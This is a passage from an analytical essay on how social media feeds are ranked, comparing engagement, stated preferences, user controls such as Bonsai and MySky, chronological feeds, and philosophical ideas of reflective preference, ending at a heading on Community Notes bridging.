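People sound less partisan when asked about kinds of content rather than particular posts. Rathje and colleagues surveyed American adults for *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content* (2024). According to Milli and colleagues' summary, respondents believed that platforms amplify negative, emotional and hostile posts but should not. Yet in the Twitter audit, a third of the political tweets in the feed built from what people said they wanted attacked the other side. The two studies involved different people, but the contrast suggests that the kinds of content people say they want can conflict with the particular items they say they want.

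One possible explanation is social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, since few people will tell a researcher that they want more divisive content. Another is that people don't think of their own side's attacks as divisive. But the participants in the audit had marked these tweets as expressing anger, frustration or hostility, and still wanted them. Fair criticism of a politician could also fit that description, and a person could want to read it while sincerely opposing divisive content.

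In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tried to avoid the problem by leaving out such labels and asking people to choose for somebody else. Their participants were Americans aged 19 to 24 who used social media for news. In a first survey, participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much they wanted similar content in an ideal feed. The researchers counted a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news but gave that kind of post at most one coin.

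Four people were excluded because they had no gap, so the study cannot show how common such gaps are. The test for a gap was also easy to meet. Ten coins spread evenly over eight posts come to 1.25 each, so someone who gave a partisan post one coin had hardly rejected it.

The final 20 participants each chose one of three imagined people: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. They named the values they thought should guide this person's feed, then ranked or discarded 15 real Facebook posts. Eleven participants mentioned accuracy or trustworthiness and nine mentioned informative content, but only five mentioned entertainment. Participants also often mentioned balance between viewpoints. One put Fox News next to CNN so that the reader would not get only one kind of content. Item-by-item questions could not have recorded this choice because it was about the whole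 feed.

The resulting feeds had more trustworthy sources near the top than a feed ordered by engagement, and about as much political variety. Kim and colleagues conclude that stated preferences need not produce echo chambers. They may be right, but unlike in the Twitter audit, participants were deciding what someone else should see, and people may be more willing to prescribe balance than to read it. Two participants, however, deliberately ranked posts to hold people's attention, as a company would. Two others wanted a trustworthy feed but ended up with attention-grabbing posts because they didn't know which news sources were reliable.

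### Ratings aimed at other people's feeds

Users also know that their reactions affect what strangers see, and some act on this. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with something, or avoided doing so, to influence other people's feeds. Some people report posts that break no rule to make them less visible. Cunningham and colleagues found that some platforms limit the influence of such reports, or score how much they trust each user. Surveys are harder to manipulate when platforms choose respondents at random, because nobody can volunteer to answer.

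People can also rate strategically to help others. Readers on TikTok have organised campaigns to engage with books by marginalised authors whom they believe the algorithm suppresses. Fedorova and colleagues show mathematically how this can work. In their model, the system finds patterns of taste in a table of everyone's ratings and discards patterns that are too weak. Suppose four readers give a popular book 1 and a niche book 0, and a fifth reader does the opposite. The strengths of the two patterns, known as singular values, are √4 = 2 and √1 = 1. If the system discards anything weaker than 1.1, it discards the fifth reader's taste completely.

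Now suppose two of the four mainstream readers also give the niche book 0.7. The weaker pattern rises to about 1.12, and the system recommends the niche book to the fifth reader while the others still get the popular one. But a campaign can fail because too many people support it. If all four mainstream readers give the niche book 0.7, the two books start to look like a single taste, the weaker pattern falls to about 0.8, and the fifth reader gets the popular book.

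Fedorova and colleagues prove that under certain conditions such a campaign improves some people's recommendations and makes nobody's worse. They also simulated one using data from Goodreads, a site where people record and review books. In the simulation, most fans of the popular titles added niche books or authors to their shelves, which improved recommendations for readers with niche tastes and barely affected overall accuracy. But bots or organised groups leaving bad reviews could exploit the same mechanism. The system also cannot easily distinguish a reader who loves a book from one who wants others to find it, so it may treat a wish about what others see as a personal preference.

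### Sincere preferences and their costs to others

A feed built on stated preferences would reflect only the judgment of the person reading it, even if everyone answered honestly and the model predicted every answer correctly. Users can report things that clicks don't show, such as regret about a video they watched to the end, and ranking by their answers sometimes benefits other people too. When Facebook added predictions of whether users would call a post "worth your time" to its ranking of political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

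But a reader who asks for attacks on the other side may be sincere and may give the same answer after a week's thought. Some of the harm falls on the people under attack, who have no say in that reader's feed, and on everyone who has to share a government with both. In the Twitter audit, Milli and colleagues found that the stated-preference feed left readers with a worse view of the other side than the chronological feed did, by 0.10 SD. They found no significant difference between the stated-preference and engagement feeds on this measure. Writers may also adapt by producing more attacks if readers keep asking for them.

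A platform could ask users whether a post is good for the world instead of whether they want to see it. That invites them to consider other people, but each answer is still one person's opinion, and partisans on both sides may think their own attacks do the world good.

Some of the conflict disappears when readers have no strong preference between posts, as the tie-breaking rule showed. But attacks on the other side still made up 17% of political tweets under that rule, and readers' ratings suggest they wanted most of them. To remove those too, a platform would have to withhold posts that some readers want.

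## Letting users choose or instruct the algorithm

A platform can ask people what they want and still make every ranking decision itself. When Facebook surveys people about Reels, the company writes the question and decides how much the answer counts. Users have authority over the ranking when they set the rule and the system follows it, even when the company would prefer a different result.

Suppose someone tells an app to show no football. If the app lowers the score of football posts by an amount the company has chosen, a sufficiently engaging one will still appear. If the app removes them all, the user has decided. Most existing controls fall somewhere between these two.

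### Controls inside the platform

Instagram's Your Algorithm feature shows users a list of topics it infers they like and lets them add or remove topics. *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the feature began as a test on Reels in October 2025, then reached the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June. Threads, another Meta app, takes requests in plain language, such as for more basketball posts during a live game. Each request expires after three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*.

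Facebook followed in October 2026. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a chatbot that takes instructions for the main feed and Reels. When users mark a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked about it. The company says recommendations update immediately.

*Designing Usable Controls for Customizable Social Media Feeds* (2025) points out that a system that learns only from behaviour leaves users unsure how to change it in a particular way. These controls solve that problem, because a person who wants less celebrity gossip can say so instead of working out which videos to scroll past. But the controls apply only to topics, not to the weights used in ranking. A user can ask for less politics but can't make a predicted reply count for less, even though the weight of a reply may be why a jibe ranks above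 an explainer. Meta also decides how much a request changes a post's ranking, so the system still treats the user's words mostly as data rather than as instructions.

### Feeds built by outsiders

Since May 2023, Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X, has let users replace the company's ranking with custom feeds made by other people. When someone opens a custom feed, the app requests posts from a server that the feed's creator runs and displays them. Researchers call this kind of third-party software "middleware" because it sits between the platform and the user.

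In *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) analysed 88,302 of these feeds and interviewed 26 people who build feeds or the tools for making them. Some creators wanted to provide something useful, others to build a community. Most are unpaid hobbyists. They get little feedback, lack detailed data on how people use their feeds, and often lack the technical skill to act on it.

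Feed creators also disagree about whether to earn more than their costs. A creator who lives on advertising has the same reason as a platform to keep people scrolling. Graze, which sells feed-building tools, already uses its home page, *Bluesky Custom Feeds*, to offer creators income and advertisers "engaged audiences".

### How Bonsai turns words into a ranking

Building a custom feed used to mean writing rules and keyword filters. Bonsai, which El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Bonsai*, developed at Princeton, starts instead from a description such as "new research on quantum computing, but no politics". It then works in four steps:

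1. A language model turns the description into suggested sources, such as accounts, hashtags and existing feeds, and a list of things to include or limit. The user can edit both.
2. The system collects up to 100 posts from each source, going back 96 hours.
3. The model scores each post from 0 to 10 against the user's instructions. Posts of a kind the user strongly prefers get 8 to 10, and those of a kind the user wants less often get 1 or 2. A post that the user never wants to see gets 0, and the system drops it.
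4. The system ranks the remaining posts by relevance, by recency and by popularity, and combines each post's three places in a weighted sum. The post with the lowest sum comes first.

The user sets the weights in the last step by choosing one of four presets. The "Balanced" preset weights the three rankings equally, while "Focused" favours relevance. The posts in the example below are invented, as are the weights in its last column.

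| Post | Place by relevance | Place by recency | Place by popularity | Sum with equal weights | Sum with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New quantum computing paper | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.33 | **1.4** |
| Joke about laboratory life | 2 | 2 | 1 | **1.67** | 1.9 |
| Conference announcement | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.7 |

The paper fits the user's description best but ranks last under equal weights, so the description determines only part of the ranking. The researchers determined another part by defining popularity so that a repost counts as three likes and a reply as two. With that definition, other people's engagement affects a feed that is supposed to follow the user's intentions.

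Fifteen Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, tried Bonsai for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025. Four put considerable effort into their feeds and found it worthwhile. Five were satisfied with their first feed after minimal edits. The other six were disappointed and either stopped using their feed or built a different one. Annotators compared a sample of posts with the users' instructions and judged that 70% were relevant and 7% should have been excluded.

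Several participants liked being able to reply to a post without prompting an algorithm to show them more of the same. But many found it tiring to say what they wanted. One wanted more control but added, "I also want to continue to be lazy".

Writing a rule also made some participants uneasy about their own preferences. One wanted to see less about a political conflict but felt it was wrong to write this down, since the people living through the conflict could not tune it out. Another said they were always creating an echo chamber through their behaviour, but it felt bad to write the rules explicitly. A third had no such trouble and asked for neutral sources with "a bit of liberal bias" and no conservative outlets. Writing instructions may make people think harder about their choices than clicking does, but it doesn't reliably make those choices less partisan.

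The study had no comparison group, and its volunteers were unusually interested in feeds, so it shows what motivated people can do with such a tool but provides little evidence of whether most people would bother to use one. El Malki and colleagues also doubt that a large platform could adopt Bonsai as it stands, because running a large language model on every post is slow and expensive.

### How MySky turns sliders into a ranking

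MySky, another feed on Bluesky, uses sliders. Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, and Renée DiResta of Georgetown University presented it in September 2026 in the article DiResta and Kramer published. The first sliders set the share of posts from each source, and raising one share lowers the others. By default, 30% of posts come from accounts the user follows, 20% from posts those accounts liked, 25% from authors and topics the user has liked before, and 25% from posts popular across the network.

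The system then gives each post two scores, one for how likely the user is to engage with it and one for how constructive it is. Each score has a default weight of 0.5. Suppose a sarcastic post scores 0.8 for engagement and 0.2 for constructiveness, while a thoughtful one scores 0.5 and 0.7. With the default weights, the thoughtful post ranks higher, at 0.6 to 0.5. If the user changes the weights to 0.8 for engagement and 0.2 for constructiveness, the sarcastic post ranks higher, at 0.68 to 0.54. Finally, the system moves posts that repeat an author or topic further down. A panel shows why each post is ranked where it is.

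Users can choose how much weight the feed gives to constructiveness, but they can't change how it is defined. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (2026), the score rewards signs of reasoning, personal experience, curiosity, compassion and respect, and penalises generalisation, scapegoating, moral outrage and toxicity. Angry posts can still count as constructive. This is a defensible view of good conversation, but a campaigner who believes that moral outrage is the right response to an injustice can only reduce the score's influence, not change what it penalises. That may change, since AT Protocol's *MySky* announces a feature that will let people describe their ideal feed in their own words.

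*GreenEarth is now MySky* (Stray, 2026) reported that MySky had over 60,000 daily users by late August 2026. This figure shows that people are willing to use such a feed, but not how many have moved a slider or whether those who did preferred the result. The evidence that constructive ranking reduces polarization comes from a separate experiment, in which researchers rather than users set the ranking.

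### A legal right to a feed without profiling

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users some power over their feeds on platforms that would not offer it voluntarily. Article 27 requires platforms to disclose how their ranking works and, if they offer several rankings, to let users switch between them easily at any time. Article 38 requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer an option without profiling, which is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict, for example, someone's interests or behaviour.

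A platform could comply with the law by showing everyone in a country the same popular videos, since the unprofiled option doesn't have to be chronological. Users can therefore refuse profiling, but the company still chooses the criteria for the feed they get instead.

Article 38 also doesn't require the unprofiled feed to be the default. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the profiled feed after they had switched away from it. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve the feed choices of users in the Netherlands.

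### What choice leaves undecided

Bluesky's *Algorithmic choice* proposes a "marketplace of algorithms" to replace the single ranking that one company controls. If it worked, perhaps nobody would need to decide what a healthy information diet is for everyone else, because each person could choose their own.

Few users adjust the controls they are given. If only 3% of MySky's daily users changed its settings, in line with what most platforms told Cunningham and colleagues about their own controls, about 1,800 people would be setting their own weights and more than 58,000 would be using Stray's. Those 58,000 did choose MySky, a more active choice than most Facebook users have made about their ranking. But the default still reflects somebody's judgment, and it affects far more people than the sliders do.

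Users who care about control may still reject a particular tool for it. MediaCat UK's *Bluesky trials agentic social app* reports that Bluesky promoted Attie, an AI app, as a way for people to control their own algorithm. By 31 March 2026, it reports, 142,695 Bluesky users had blocked Attie's account and 2,259 had followed it. Many of those blocks probably came from shared lists that automatically block AI accounts, so they reflect attitudes to AI more than attitudes to control.

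El Malki and colleagues warn of "user agency theatre", in which a company justifies leaving everything else unchanged by pointing to controls that hardly anyone uses. But a rarely used control can still be valuable. Someone recovering from an eating disorder may benefit greatly from a reliable way to block dieting videos, even if nobody else uses it.

People could also delegate the work by picking a feed they trust, much as they pick a newspaper. This protects them only if they can tell a good algorithm from a bad one. Schleef (2026) tested this in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* with 284 people in the United States. They chose from lists of lotteries that paid $10, $5 or nothing, so Schleef could calculate what each choice was worth. One algorithm ranked the lotteries to suit the participant's attitude to risk. The other also favoured lotteries that would cost a platform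 less. Schleef did not tell participants how the algorithms worked, but they made ten choices with each. With the second algorithm, the lotteries they chose had an expected value about $0.70 lower.

Participants then received $1, which they could spend to make one of the algorithms more likely to be used for a final ten choices. On average they spent $0.14 in favour of the better one, but those who had gained more from it hardly paid more. In an earlier version of the paper, with 298 participants, Schleef estimated that each extra dollar of gain raised the payment by $0.15. In the July 2026 revision, the estimate is about $0.08, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

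Schleef concludes that offering a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect consumers, but the price makes this result hard to interpret. Spending the whole dollar raised the chance of getting the better algorithm from 50% to 100%, which was worth only half the difference in payoff between the two algorithms, or about $0.35 on average. As Schleef acknowledges in the revision, every participant would have maximised their expected payoff by spending nothing. People who understood this would also have shown no link between how much they stood to gain and how much they paid. More worryingly, 88 of the 298 participants in the earlier version paid to make the worse algorithm more likely.

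Choosing a feed is harder in some ways than choosing among lotteries, because posts don't come with stated odds. But users have months to compare feeds, and they can read reviews or ask friends.

Even a well-informed choice, such as the Bonsai user's exclusion of conservative outlets may have been, leaves aside the costs to other people.

### Whether a chronological feed avoids judgment

A chronological feed doesn't require anyone to score posts, but it favors accounts that post often. If a user follows 100 accounts, of which 99 post once a day and one posts 40 times, that one account takes up 29% of the feed. Anyone who defends this as fair is applying the standard that each post deserves equal treatment, however many its author writes.

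The largest test of chronological feeds was a three-month experiment on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, worked with Meta to study more than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. People randomly assigned a chronological feed spent less time on the apps than those who kept the usual ranking, and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, the share from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, though from a low level, while uncivil content fell by almost half.

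These changes had no significant effect on affective polarization, political knowledge or views on issues. Bagchi and colleagues noted in a 2024 letter to *Science* that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study. The usual ranking may therefore have looked better than it would have at other times.

Gauthier and colleagues (2026) found in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that the effect of switching feeds depended on which feed people started with. They randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved some opinions to the right. Users who made this switch became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as crime and immigration, and 7.4 points less likely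 to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly changed affective polarization or party identification.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry partly to whom people follow. The algorithm showed users more conservative content and led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. A chronological feed can therefore still reflect an algorithm's earlier influence through the accounts a user follows. This also helps explain why Guess and colleagues, who tested only what happens when people leave an algorithmic feed, found so little change in attitudes.

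Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, reported on 8 September that the Australian government was moving ahead with a plan to make chronological feeds the default and algorithmic ranking opt-in. Meta and other companies have long argued that people say they prefer chronological feeds but use the apps less when they have them. Hutchinson asks whether lower use would be a bad thing.

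The American experiments suggest that Australians would spend less time on the apps, but they are weaker evidence about the political effects, because they changed the feeds of a few thousand people while publishers and politicians kept writing for the algorithm. If a whole country changed its default, accounts would gain more from frequent posting, and many would presumably post more often. Australians who wanted the algorithm could turn it back on, but for everyone who never opened the settings, the government's judgment would replace the company's.

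## What users would want on reflection

By the standard of reflective preference, a good feed contains what its user would choose to see after informed and unhurried thought. Unlike a stated preference, a reflective preference may be one the user has never expressed or even formed. The model of the user who stays too long already relies on something similar, since it counts only the interests of the part of the person that thinks ahead.

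Ruth, an imaginary user, watches an hour of political outrage on her phone most nights, with ministers dodging questions, landlords evicting families, and people shouting at both. When the app asks, she says she wants less of it. Later, after thinking it over at length, she decides that anger at injustice is a duty, and that the people who stay calm about evictions are mostly those who will never face one. Her considered view now matches her clicks rather than her survey answers. A platform that wants to respect that view has to decide what kind of thinking counts as reflection.

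### Four versions of reflection

**Second-order desires.** The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that humans are distinctive in their ability to step back from their own desires, which he described in a lecture as "a sort of division within our minds" (Frankfurt, 2005). Notes for students at Pomona College set out the definitions from his 1971 paper. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as watch a clip. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. In a second-order volition, the person also wants that desire to be the one that moves them to act. A doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving in order to understand patients has a second-order desire but no second-order volition, because the doctor doesn't want to take the drug.

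Frankfurt compared three addicts. An unwilling addict wishes the craving didn't move him, a willing addict is delighted that it does, and a "wanton" never considers the question. All three take the drug. Ruth resembles the unwilling addict when she answers the survey and the willing one on Sunday, and her viewing history would look the same either way. Brown therefore argues that recommender systems which learn from behaviour frustrate second-order desires by design. For Brown, being authentic partly means acting on desires one endorses, and an experiment by Allcott and colleagues is evidence that many people fail to do so. Participants could set hard-to-override limits on their phone use. Without any incentive, 78% set binding limits and kept them to the final weeks, and the experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day.

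**The fully informed self.** Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines giving a person complete information about themselves and their circumstances, and unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination. He then asks what this informed person would want their actual, ill-informed self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. "Lonnie-Plus", who knows this, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Ruth-Plus would similarly know which clips are misleading, what they do to Ruth's sleep, and whether her anger has ever led her to help anyone.

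A platform can ask people afterwards whether their time was well spent. This is the easiest kind of reflection to measure, but the answer may depend on when the platform asks. A user may regret spending an hour on the platform at midnight, then be glad of it a year later because it led her to join a tenants' group.

Brown argues that people learn what they want from friends and relatives as well as from introspection. A mother might ask a son who hopes to become an oncologist how he would feel about giving patients bad news several times a month. More formally, a group of users could read evidence and argue about it before deciding what they want. Their conclusions may depend on who they talk to. Ruth could reach one conclusion with the tenants' group and another with a brother who rents out flats.

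### The argument for ranking by reflection

The argument for using reflective preferences has four premises:

1. What people conclude after informed and unhurried thought is a better guide to what they should see than what they click on or say in passing.
2. Such thought would lead each person to a definite conclusion.
3. That conclusion has authority over the person as they are now.
4. A platform can estimate it well enough to rank by it.

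If all four are true, a platform can discount habit and misinformation without imposing anyone else's taste. People also defer to reflection in their own lives. Railton observes that when people doubt whether something they want is good for them, they usually feel they know too little about it or suspect that a few striking features have captivated them. Learning that they would still want it if they were fully informed would ease the doubt.

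It is less obvious why informed judgment should count for more. David Enoch raised this problem in 2005, in a passage quoted in Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*. It makes sense to check a watch's batteries because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Likewise, if a feed is good for Ruth because she judges it to be, it is unclear why her judgment on Sunday should outrank her judgment at midnight. If she judges more accurately on Sunday, then some fact independent of her judgment makes the feed good for her, and that fact is the standard.

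Railton accepts a version of this. Facts about Lonnie's body make fluids good for him, and Lonnie-Plus recommends fluids because of those facts. This explanation works well for dehydration and would work for Ruth's sleep, but no comparable fact about Ruth determines whether she has a duty to be angry.

It is also unclear where reflection should stop. Ruth wants to watch outrage but sometimes wishes she didn't. She could also come to disapprove of that wish, as an excuse that comfortable people make. The notes from Pomona College raise the question of why third-order or fourth-order desires shouldn't count too. Scanlon notes that Frankfurt later put more weight on whether a person identifies wholeheartedly with a desire. That gives a clear answer for someone who has made up their mind, but not for Ruth, who changes hers between Sunday and Monday night.

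### Whether reflection leads to one answer

If Ruth first learns how producers edit outrage clips to remove context, and then meets a family who have lost their home, she may listen to the family with some suspicion. If she meets the family first, she may regard the editing as a small fault in a good cause. The same information can leave her with different views, depending on the order in which she learns it. Railton's account works only if that order does not matter in the end, which he concedes is "a big 'if'".

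In a 1988 critique of a similar theory by Richard Brandt, David Velleman argued that the same fact can affect people's desires differently depending on how they represent it to themselves. A table of eviction figures and a film of one eviction may support the same conclusion about housing but leave Ruth with different wishes. To find out what Ruth would want if she were well informed, a platform has to decide how to inform her, but her reflective preference was supposed to guide that kind of decision.

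Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the whole approach is unworkable. As Gwern outlines the reasoning, some things about a life can be learned only by living it, so a fully informed adviser would have to live every life on offer. An adviser who lived them in sequence would remember the earlier lives during the later ones, and so would not experience the later ones as the actual person would. An adviser who forgot each life before starting the next might judge the lives differently at different times, and it is unclear how to combine those judgments. To compare a calm feed with an angry one, Ruth-Plus would have to experience the calm one as someone who had never watched outrage, and the angry one as someone who had never given it up.

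Gwern replies that the argument works only if the adviser must never make a mistake. People make rough comparisons between lives all the time, and a platform has the easier job of comparing feeds. This is a good reply for the many cases in which nearly every route leads to the same answer. Almost nobody, for example, would decide after careful thought that they wanted more fabricated news. But Ruth's routes lead to different answers on the main question, and tolerating more error doesn't settle it. One reader responding to Gwern suggests that if some informed selves prefer one life and some another, the two lives may be incomparable. In that case Ruth's reflective preference would permit either feed, and somebody would have to choose between them on other grounds.

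### Whether the informed self speaks for the actual one

A person's fully informed self might also be too different from the actual person for its desires to be a good guide. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving theorems. The informed self's wish to work on a hard theorem has little bearing on what would be good for the labourer. Railton avoids this problem by asking what the informed self would want the actual self to want.

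But an adviser needs some basis for the advice. Shemmer points out that the informed self might want leisure for itself and hard work for its actual counterpart. Railton could require the adviser to be benevolent, but benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the account was meant to explain. Shemmer suggests requiring only that someone the actual person has good reason to trust could see why the advice is justified. If the informed self goes through a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require, it may sincerely want the actual self to convert too, and the actual self may reasonably refuse. Shemmer thinks that even the best version of Railton's account, with such limits on the advice, doesn't match what people ordinarily mean by well-being.

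The requirement is still useful for feeds. If Ruth-Plus learned everything and became a Stoic who considered all anger a mistake, an app that hid angry posts on her advice would be imposing a philosophy that Ruth has no reason to accept. Ruth would have a reason to accept advice to skip clips with false captions, because she already wants to know what happened. Appeals to an informed self are therefore more convincing about accuracy than about tone.

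Even a trustworthy adviser might answer a different question from Ruth's. Railton's account concerns "non-moral" good, meaning what is good for the person, whereas Ruth's conclusion on Sunday was about what she owes other people. Doing one's duty can be bad for oneself, so Ruth-Plus could consistently think that the outrage is bad for Ruth and that she should watch it anyway. In a later paper, Sobel discusses a model that does not distinguish preferences connected to a person's well-being from those that come from team spirit, patriotism or morality. A platform that used such a model would show Ruth the evictions, while one that aimed at her well-being might show her fewer, and both could truthfully say that they were following her reflective preferences.

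### How a feed changes the person who judges it

A feed can change the preferences its user later judges it by, much as X's algorithm had a lasting effect on whom people followed.

Suppose Ruth spends a year with either an angry feed or a calm one, and then rates both out of 10. These invented figures show how she might answer:

| | Rating of the angry feed | Rating of the calm feed |
|---|---|---|
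| Ruth after a year of the angry feed | **7** | 4 |
| Ruth after a year of the calm feed | 3 | **8** |

Suppose a user could spend a year with either an angry feed or a calm one. After the angry year, she would think the calm feed hides what matters, and after the calm year, she would think the angry feed wore her out and helped nobody. She may be sincere, well informed and unhurried in both cases. If the platform chose a feed for her and asked a year later whether it had chosen well, she would say yes either way.

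In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, the philosopher Krister Bykvist proposes resolving such cases by counting only how people feel about a life while they are leading it, and ignoring how they would have felt about it if they had never led it. For Ruth, this means ignoring the 4 and the 3 and comparing the 7 with the 8, which favours the calm feed. The comparison works only if both Ruths use the scale in the same way. It also ignores the possibility that the second Ruth is more content because she no longer hears about evictions. And a company that tried to maximise such ratings could succeed by making its users easier to please.

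Asking people to reflect can change their preferences too. Railton acknowledges this and compares it to a measurement that disturbs what it measures. He thinks this problem calls for caution rather than scepticism.

Some of these changes are welcome. Brown considers self-understanding part of authenticity too, and gives the example of Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after noticing how many series with lesbian storylines Netflix recommended to her. The recommendations prompted her to ask the question, but she answered it herself. Strict user control might have prevented this, since House would probably not have requested such series.

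Recommendations can also mislead. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim woman whose feed is full of posts for conservative Muslims. Farah concludes that she has been behaving like a conservative, so she sees less of her conservative relatives. In fact, the system was responding to her neighbourhood. Brown therefore wants platforms to explain what they mean by "users like you". Ruth could then learn whether the app shows her evictions because she always watches to the end or because her neighbours do.

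### An experiment with ideal preferences

Whether a platform can estimate what users would want on reflection is partly an empirical question. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) came closest to testing it. The researchers showed 898 people 52 posts about news articles and asked them to rate, on a 100-point scale, how much they would "actually" want to read each article and how much they would "ideally" want to. Participants also rated how likely they were to read each article now or save it for later. The researchers used these ratings for 42 articles to train models that predicted both kinds of preference for the other ten.

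Another 6,488 people then rated the 42 posts and received one recommendation from the remaining ten articles. The researchers randomly assigned each person the article the model predicted they would actually want most, the one it predicted they would ideally want most, or a random one. Participants could choose the recommended article or a random one instead, but everyone read the recommendation regardless of their choice, so the researchers could compare everyone's reactions. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal recommendations would have differed.

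| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (7-point scale) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (7-point scale) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (7-point scale) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would pay for the service per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |
| Would use the service again (7-point scale) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

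People enjoyed the ideal recommendations less but valued them more. A company that counted only clicks would have picked the service that people were less willing to pay for. But the payments were hypothetical, and the difference in willingness to use the service again was small.

The experiment involved little reflection. Participants expressed their ideals by moving a slider, without further information or time to think, so these ratings are closer to stated preferences. After reading, they did look back on how they had spent their time, but only on a few minutes of it. They may also have felt they ought to be better off for reading a worthy article. For example, the ideal model recommended personal finance tips more often, while the actual model more often recommended a paternity scandal.

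The models also missed people's ideal ratings by an average of 24 points out of 100. Their top pick was among a person's own top three at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% for a random guess. Personalising the recommendations raised actual ratings by 6.6 points compared with giving everyone the most popular article overall, but it raised ideal ratings by only 3.2. Perhaps people's ideals are more alike than their wants, or perhaps people agree about which answer sounds respectable. Either way, a model trained on such answers would probably guess that Ruth ideally wants calm, even-handed reporting, which is what she tells the app but not what she concluded on Sunday.

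Khambatta and colleagues also found a hint that reading changes later preferences. Among people who had not chosen to read their article, those who got an ideal recommendation rated themselves 0.27 points more likely, on the 7-point scale, to read similar articles in future than those who got an actual one. The researchers had not predicted this, and they had only borderline evidence that the effect differed between people who had chosen to read and those who hadn't.

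### Ranking posts by a user's values

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from people's general values instead of their opinions of particular articles. It uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, as Epstein and colleagues did in their study of X. A language model scores how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system ranks posts by the weighted sum.

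The following scores are invented. "Equality" covers justice and protection for all people, and "respect" means not upsetting or harming others.

| Post | Equality | Respect | Total with weights 1 and 0 | Total with weights 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furious video of an eviction | 6 | 0 | **6** | 6 |
| Calm explainer on eviction law | 4 | 3 | 4 | **7** |

If Ruth cares only about equality, the furious video ranks first, but if she gives respect the same weight, the explainer ranks first. The sliders let her express a view about anger, but she has to form it herself. The scoring also doesn't penalize posts that contradict a value. They get a 0, the same as unrelated posts, so an insult and a weather forecast get the same score for respect.

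The researchers tested the method on American users' own X feeds. In the first study, 141 people answered a 57-item questionnaire about their values. They then saw two unlabelled feeds side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value that mattered to them, and had to say which contained more of that value. They were right 76% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In the second study, 250 people used sliders to set the weights of the values, then tried to recognise the resulting feed. Those who had changed one slider succeeded 73% of the time, and those who had changed more than one, 62%.

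These results show that people can usually see their chosen values in the new ranking, but not that they would endorse that ranking. Someone who set the sliders carelessly might recognise the result just as well. Each study also lasted only one session, so neither can show whether people would keep using such a feed or be glad they had.

The questionnaire comes somewhat closer to reflection because it asks what matters to people in general rather than what they feel like reading. Among the 47 people who could adjust all 19 sliders, the average correlation between their settings and their questionnaire answers was 0.39. The feeds they made had almost no correlation with X's order (0.06, where 1 means an identical order). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as a sign that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. But sorting posts by length might also produce an order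 unlike X's, so the low correlation doesn't show that the users' order is better.

The feeds people made with these sliders ranked posts about other people's welfare higher than X did, but Jahanbakhsh and colleagues worry that users could shut out values they don't share. They suggest limiting how far anyone can raise or lower a value relative to the rest of the population, or using bridging to find posts that express opposing values but have broad appeal. With either change, Ruth's feed would no longer depend only on her judgment, however carefully she had reflected.

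## Bridging: how Community Notes measures agreement between opposed groups

Bridging relies on approval from people who usually disagree, whereas a platform that goes by Ruth's clicks, survey answers or considered views relies on her judgment alone. X has used bridging since 2022 to decide which Community Notes appear under misleading posts.

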